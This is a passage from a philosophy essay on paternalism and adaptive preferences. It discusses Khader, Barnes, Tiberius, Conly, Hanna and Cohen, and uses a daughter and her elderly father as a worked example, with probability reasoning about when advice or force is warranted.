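Philosophers similarly disagree about women who put up with abuse. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion on one such case, contrasts two families of theories. According to the first, a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or isn't acting in keeping with who she is. According to the second, accepting it can be a sound response to her alternatives. If she has no money and nowhere to go, the fact that she stays is little evidence of what she values. A friend will learn more about her values by finding her a safe flat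 and seeing whether she stays than by diagnosing her.

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, concludes that identifying an adaptive preference requires a theory of the good. On her view, helpers can't simply treat oppression as an undercutting defeater, saying only that the woman's preference isn't really her own, while staying neutral about what a good life is. She uses examples from development work to argue that this neutral approach doesn't single out the preferences that seem suspect to us and gives public institutions poor guidance about what to do.

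If Khader is right, the helper has to offer a rebutting defeater, which means claiming that what a woman wants is bad for her, and the helper may be wrong about that. Showing that she came to want it under bad conditions isn't enough, because people also learn patience, thrift and loyalty under bad conditions. In a later book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader proposes that institutions should intervene through deliberation, respecting the women's agency and culture and aiming at their own deeply held desires to flourish. A charity that worked this way would depart from what women say they want today but would still look for its goal among things they care about.

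The idea of adaptive preference can go badly wrong when applied to disabled people. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that a helper could dismiss many of their preferences as adaptive simply because they are content with bodies that other people would hate to have. Most doctors in Iezzoni and colleagues' survey believed that significant disability makes life worse, and a doctor who believes this could use the idea to discount every patient who told her otherwise. Her patients would suffer a further wrong, since disabled people already have trouble getting others to believe them.

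Much of what people use the idea of adaptive preferences to argue for doesn't require distrusting anyone. A person's preference can be a good guide to what would make her life go well even if it is a bad guide to what she is owed. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair says she doesn't mind never getting into the town hall. The council still owes her a ramp, because her claim to enter public buildings doesn't depend on how much she minds. It can build the ramp without deciding that she is deluded, and she doesn't have to use it.

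### Disagreement and oddity

A helper's disagreement does not by itself defeat the presumption. If it did, the presumption would fail whenever it was needed, since deference matters only when the helper disagrees. In the calculation, the daughter's dissent counts as evidence and lowers the chance that her father is right from 80% to 63%. But it can't lower that chance below 50% as long as he is the more reliable of the two.

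Having more relatives disagree with the father seems to change this. If the daughter's brother is also right 70% of the time and also favours the flat, the father's chance of being right falls to 42%. But that holds only if the brother formed his opinion independently, which relatives seldom do. He has probably heard about the stairs from his sister, and he shares her fear of a phone call from the hospital. Relatives can also err in the same direction, as the families in Hara and colleagues' study tended to. If five relatives share the same fear, the other four add little to what the first one said. The daughter should therefore give her father her reasons rather than tell him how many relatives agree with her. If one of those reasons is that he has left the gas on twice this month, that may well be a defeater, whether or not anybody disagrees with him.

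The oddity of a person's aim doesn't defeat the presumption either. Cholbi borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who wants to turn on every radio he comes across. Most of us can't see anything good in this. The most natural response is to ask him why, and he might say that silent rooms remind him of the months after his wife died. Other people may need to hear a person's reasons before they can recognise his aim, though, as Cholbi says, they needn't share those reasons to respect it.

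An odd answer is a good reason to check that one has understood it. If the father ticks a box saying that he would rather live to a hundred in a nursing home than to eighty-five in his own house, his daughter should first suspect that he misread the question or ticked the wrong box. If he says the same thing next week in his own words, she has learned something surprising about him. It then doesn't matter how rare the preference is among men his age, because she is trying to help him in particular.

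### Why advice needs less evidence than force

Tiberius draws many of these considerations together in four conditions. She thinks it can make sense to discount or override someone's current values for the sake of that person's well-being if:

- the values are truly harmful to the person;
- the person could change;
- the helper stands in the right relationship to the person, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in saying difficult things, and how far their lives are intertwined;
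- the helper is in a good position to know all this.

A value that is merely less than ideal doesn't meet the first condition, which rules out most family arguments. Tiberius's examples of values that do meet it are those of someone addicted to drugs and someone who has been in a cult long enough to value it sincerely. She points out that even an unsuitable value usually gives a person some pleasure and sense of achievement when they succeed by it, and a helper who overrides the value takes these away.

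The third condition has several parts because each can be missing on its own. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else, but neither can assume that the other wishes them well. Many parents care about nothing more than their grown-up children's welfare but give poor advice because they still see them as they were at twelve. The daughter has the opposite difficulty with her father, since she may remember him as he was at fifty and be shocked by how slowly he climbs the stairs. A therapist can manage with less intimate knowledge because she is trained and knows how people generally change.

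The calculation can show why Tiberius makes these conditions stricter for more intrusive help. If the stakes are equal and overriding him does 5 units of harm, the daughter should force the move only when her chance of being right is above 75%. Advice is different because her father can reject it. Its direct harm might be only an awkward lunch, counted as 0.5. If she would persuade him one time in four when she is right and one time in twenty when she is wrong, advice does more good than harm as long as her chance of being right is above one in three. In their original disagreement it was 37%, so she should speak up even though he is probably right.

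All of that depends on his ability to tell good advice from bad. If she would persuade him one time in four whether she was right or wrong, she would need to be more than 60% sure before she spoke. Pressure weakens that ability. Cholbi cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that giving someone sound reasons can still be disrespectful, for instance if you overwhelm them with reasons and rush their decision. If the daughter arrives with a folder of statistics and an estate agent who needs an answer by five o'clock, her father has little chance to judge her advice, so it loses most of what made it safer than force.

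### Conly and Hanna

Conly would take the 5 points out of the calculation. She counts the distress people feel when others interfere with them, but she thinks autonomy isn't valuable enough in itself to make up for what people lose by choosing badly. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and make people save more. In her view, people respect autonomy because they assume humans are good at running their own lives, but psychologists have shown that they often aren't. Education hasn't been enough to fix this. When she wrote, about one American adult in five still smoked, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

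She also disputes the lines other philosophers draw between acceptable and unacceptable interference. People can be more or less informed, and their choices more or less voluntary, so she sees no natural point at which interference becomes wrong. She asks why a government may tax cigarettes until nobody can afford them but may not ban them. In her view, only the costs and benefits should decide whether to interfere. She does not think interfering is disrespectful, because it reflects an accurate estimate of people's abilities.

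Conly is less opposed to the presumption than all this suggests, because she wants to help people reach their own goals and thinks they mostly go wrong about how to get there. But a ban also ranks people's values, and its ranking may differ from theirs. A smoker may care about both his health and his evening cigarette, and Conly can't say that he has chosen the wrong means until she knows how much of one he would give up for the other. She may be right about smokers who long to stop, but if a smoker has thought about it and would accept a shorter life, a ban replaces his ranking with the government's.

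Her argument about lines doesn't establish her conclusion, because two cases can differ clearly even if no exact line separates them. The man with the antifreeze doesn't know what he is drinking, while the father knows he lives with stairs. Her evidence about human error also applies to the people who would interfere. She replies that officials judge better because they aren't tempted by the cigarette at that moment. That removes one source of error, but the helpers in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment made a different error when they applied their own aspirations to decisions about other people's money.

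The deeper disagreement is about why we should respect people's right to run their own lives. Feinberg and Cholbi hold that we should because the lives are theirs. Evidence that people run their lives badly would be decisive if they had this right only because they were good at it.

The philosopher Jason Hanna challenges that idea more directly in *In Our Best Interest*, his 2018 defence of paternalism, which Cohen reviews. Hanna claims that there is "nothing distinctively objectionable about paternalism". He holds that there is always a reason to interfere with someone if doing so would advance that person's interests, and that interference is permissible when it is best for that person overall and wrongs nobody else. He argues that many familiar complaints are really about paternalism done badly. If officials enforce drug laws in a discriminatory way, for example, the fault lies in the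 discrimination. As for the complaint that paternalism is insulting, hardly anyone now feels insulted by having to wear a seat belt.

Hanna has a good argument against Feinberg, who would not make motorcyclists wear helmets but would allow a law that made them take a safety course before deciding. Hanna asks what justifies the course. If the rider's own interests justify it, the law may sometimes override his wishes for his own good. If they don't, the course is as wrong as the helmet law. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks every part of a person's freedom is absolutely protected, but less of one for someone who thinks the presumption can be outweighed in small matters but not in large ones. The course takes one Saturday, checks whether the rider knows what he is doing, and leaves the decision to him. A defender of the course should concede that it is a little paternalistic and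 argue that it is worth it.

Cohen finds Hanna's arguments compelling if all that matters is advancing people's interests, but he doubts that this is all that matters. Drawing on Glod's work, he imagines someone who doesn't want to fail but would rather be free to fail than have others prevent it. She thinks gains in her welfare that she hasn't agreed to give no one a reason to interfere with her. Cohen thinks her view is reasonable, and that people who hold it have a special objection to paternalism, even when it would leave them better off. He accepts that this may count against some popular policies, such as compulsory pensions and prescription rules, so far as they are justified only by the good of the people they restrict.

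Hanna could reply that his view can count her freedom to fail among her interests if she values it. But she, like Bob when he refused the feeding tube, denies that other people may weigh her interests for her. Hanna's argument gives her little reason to change her mind, because he sets aside the possibility that interference might disrespect someone's autonomy even when it is best for her.

Not everyone is like her. Some smokers would be grateful if somebody took their cigarettes away, so a single law for all smokers will disappoint either them or those who want to be left alone. Glod focuses mainly on the state for a related reason, because he thinks paternalism between individuals is better judged case by case. The daughter is dealing only with her father, and she can ask him whether he would want her to intervene. If he tells her to lock up the ladder every autumn because he knows he will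 be tempted to climb up to the gutters, she can do so.
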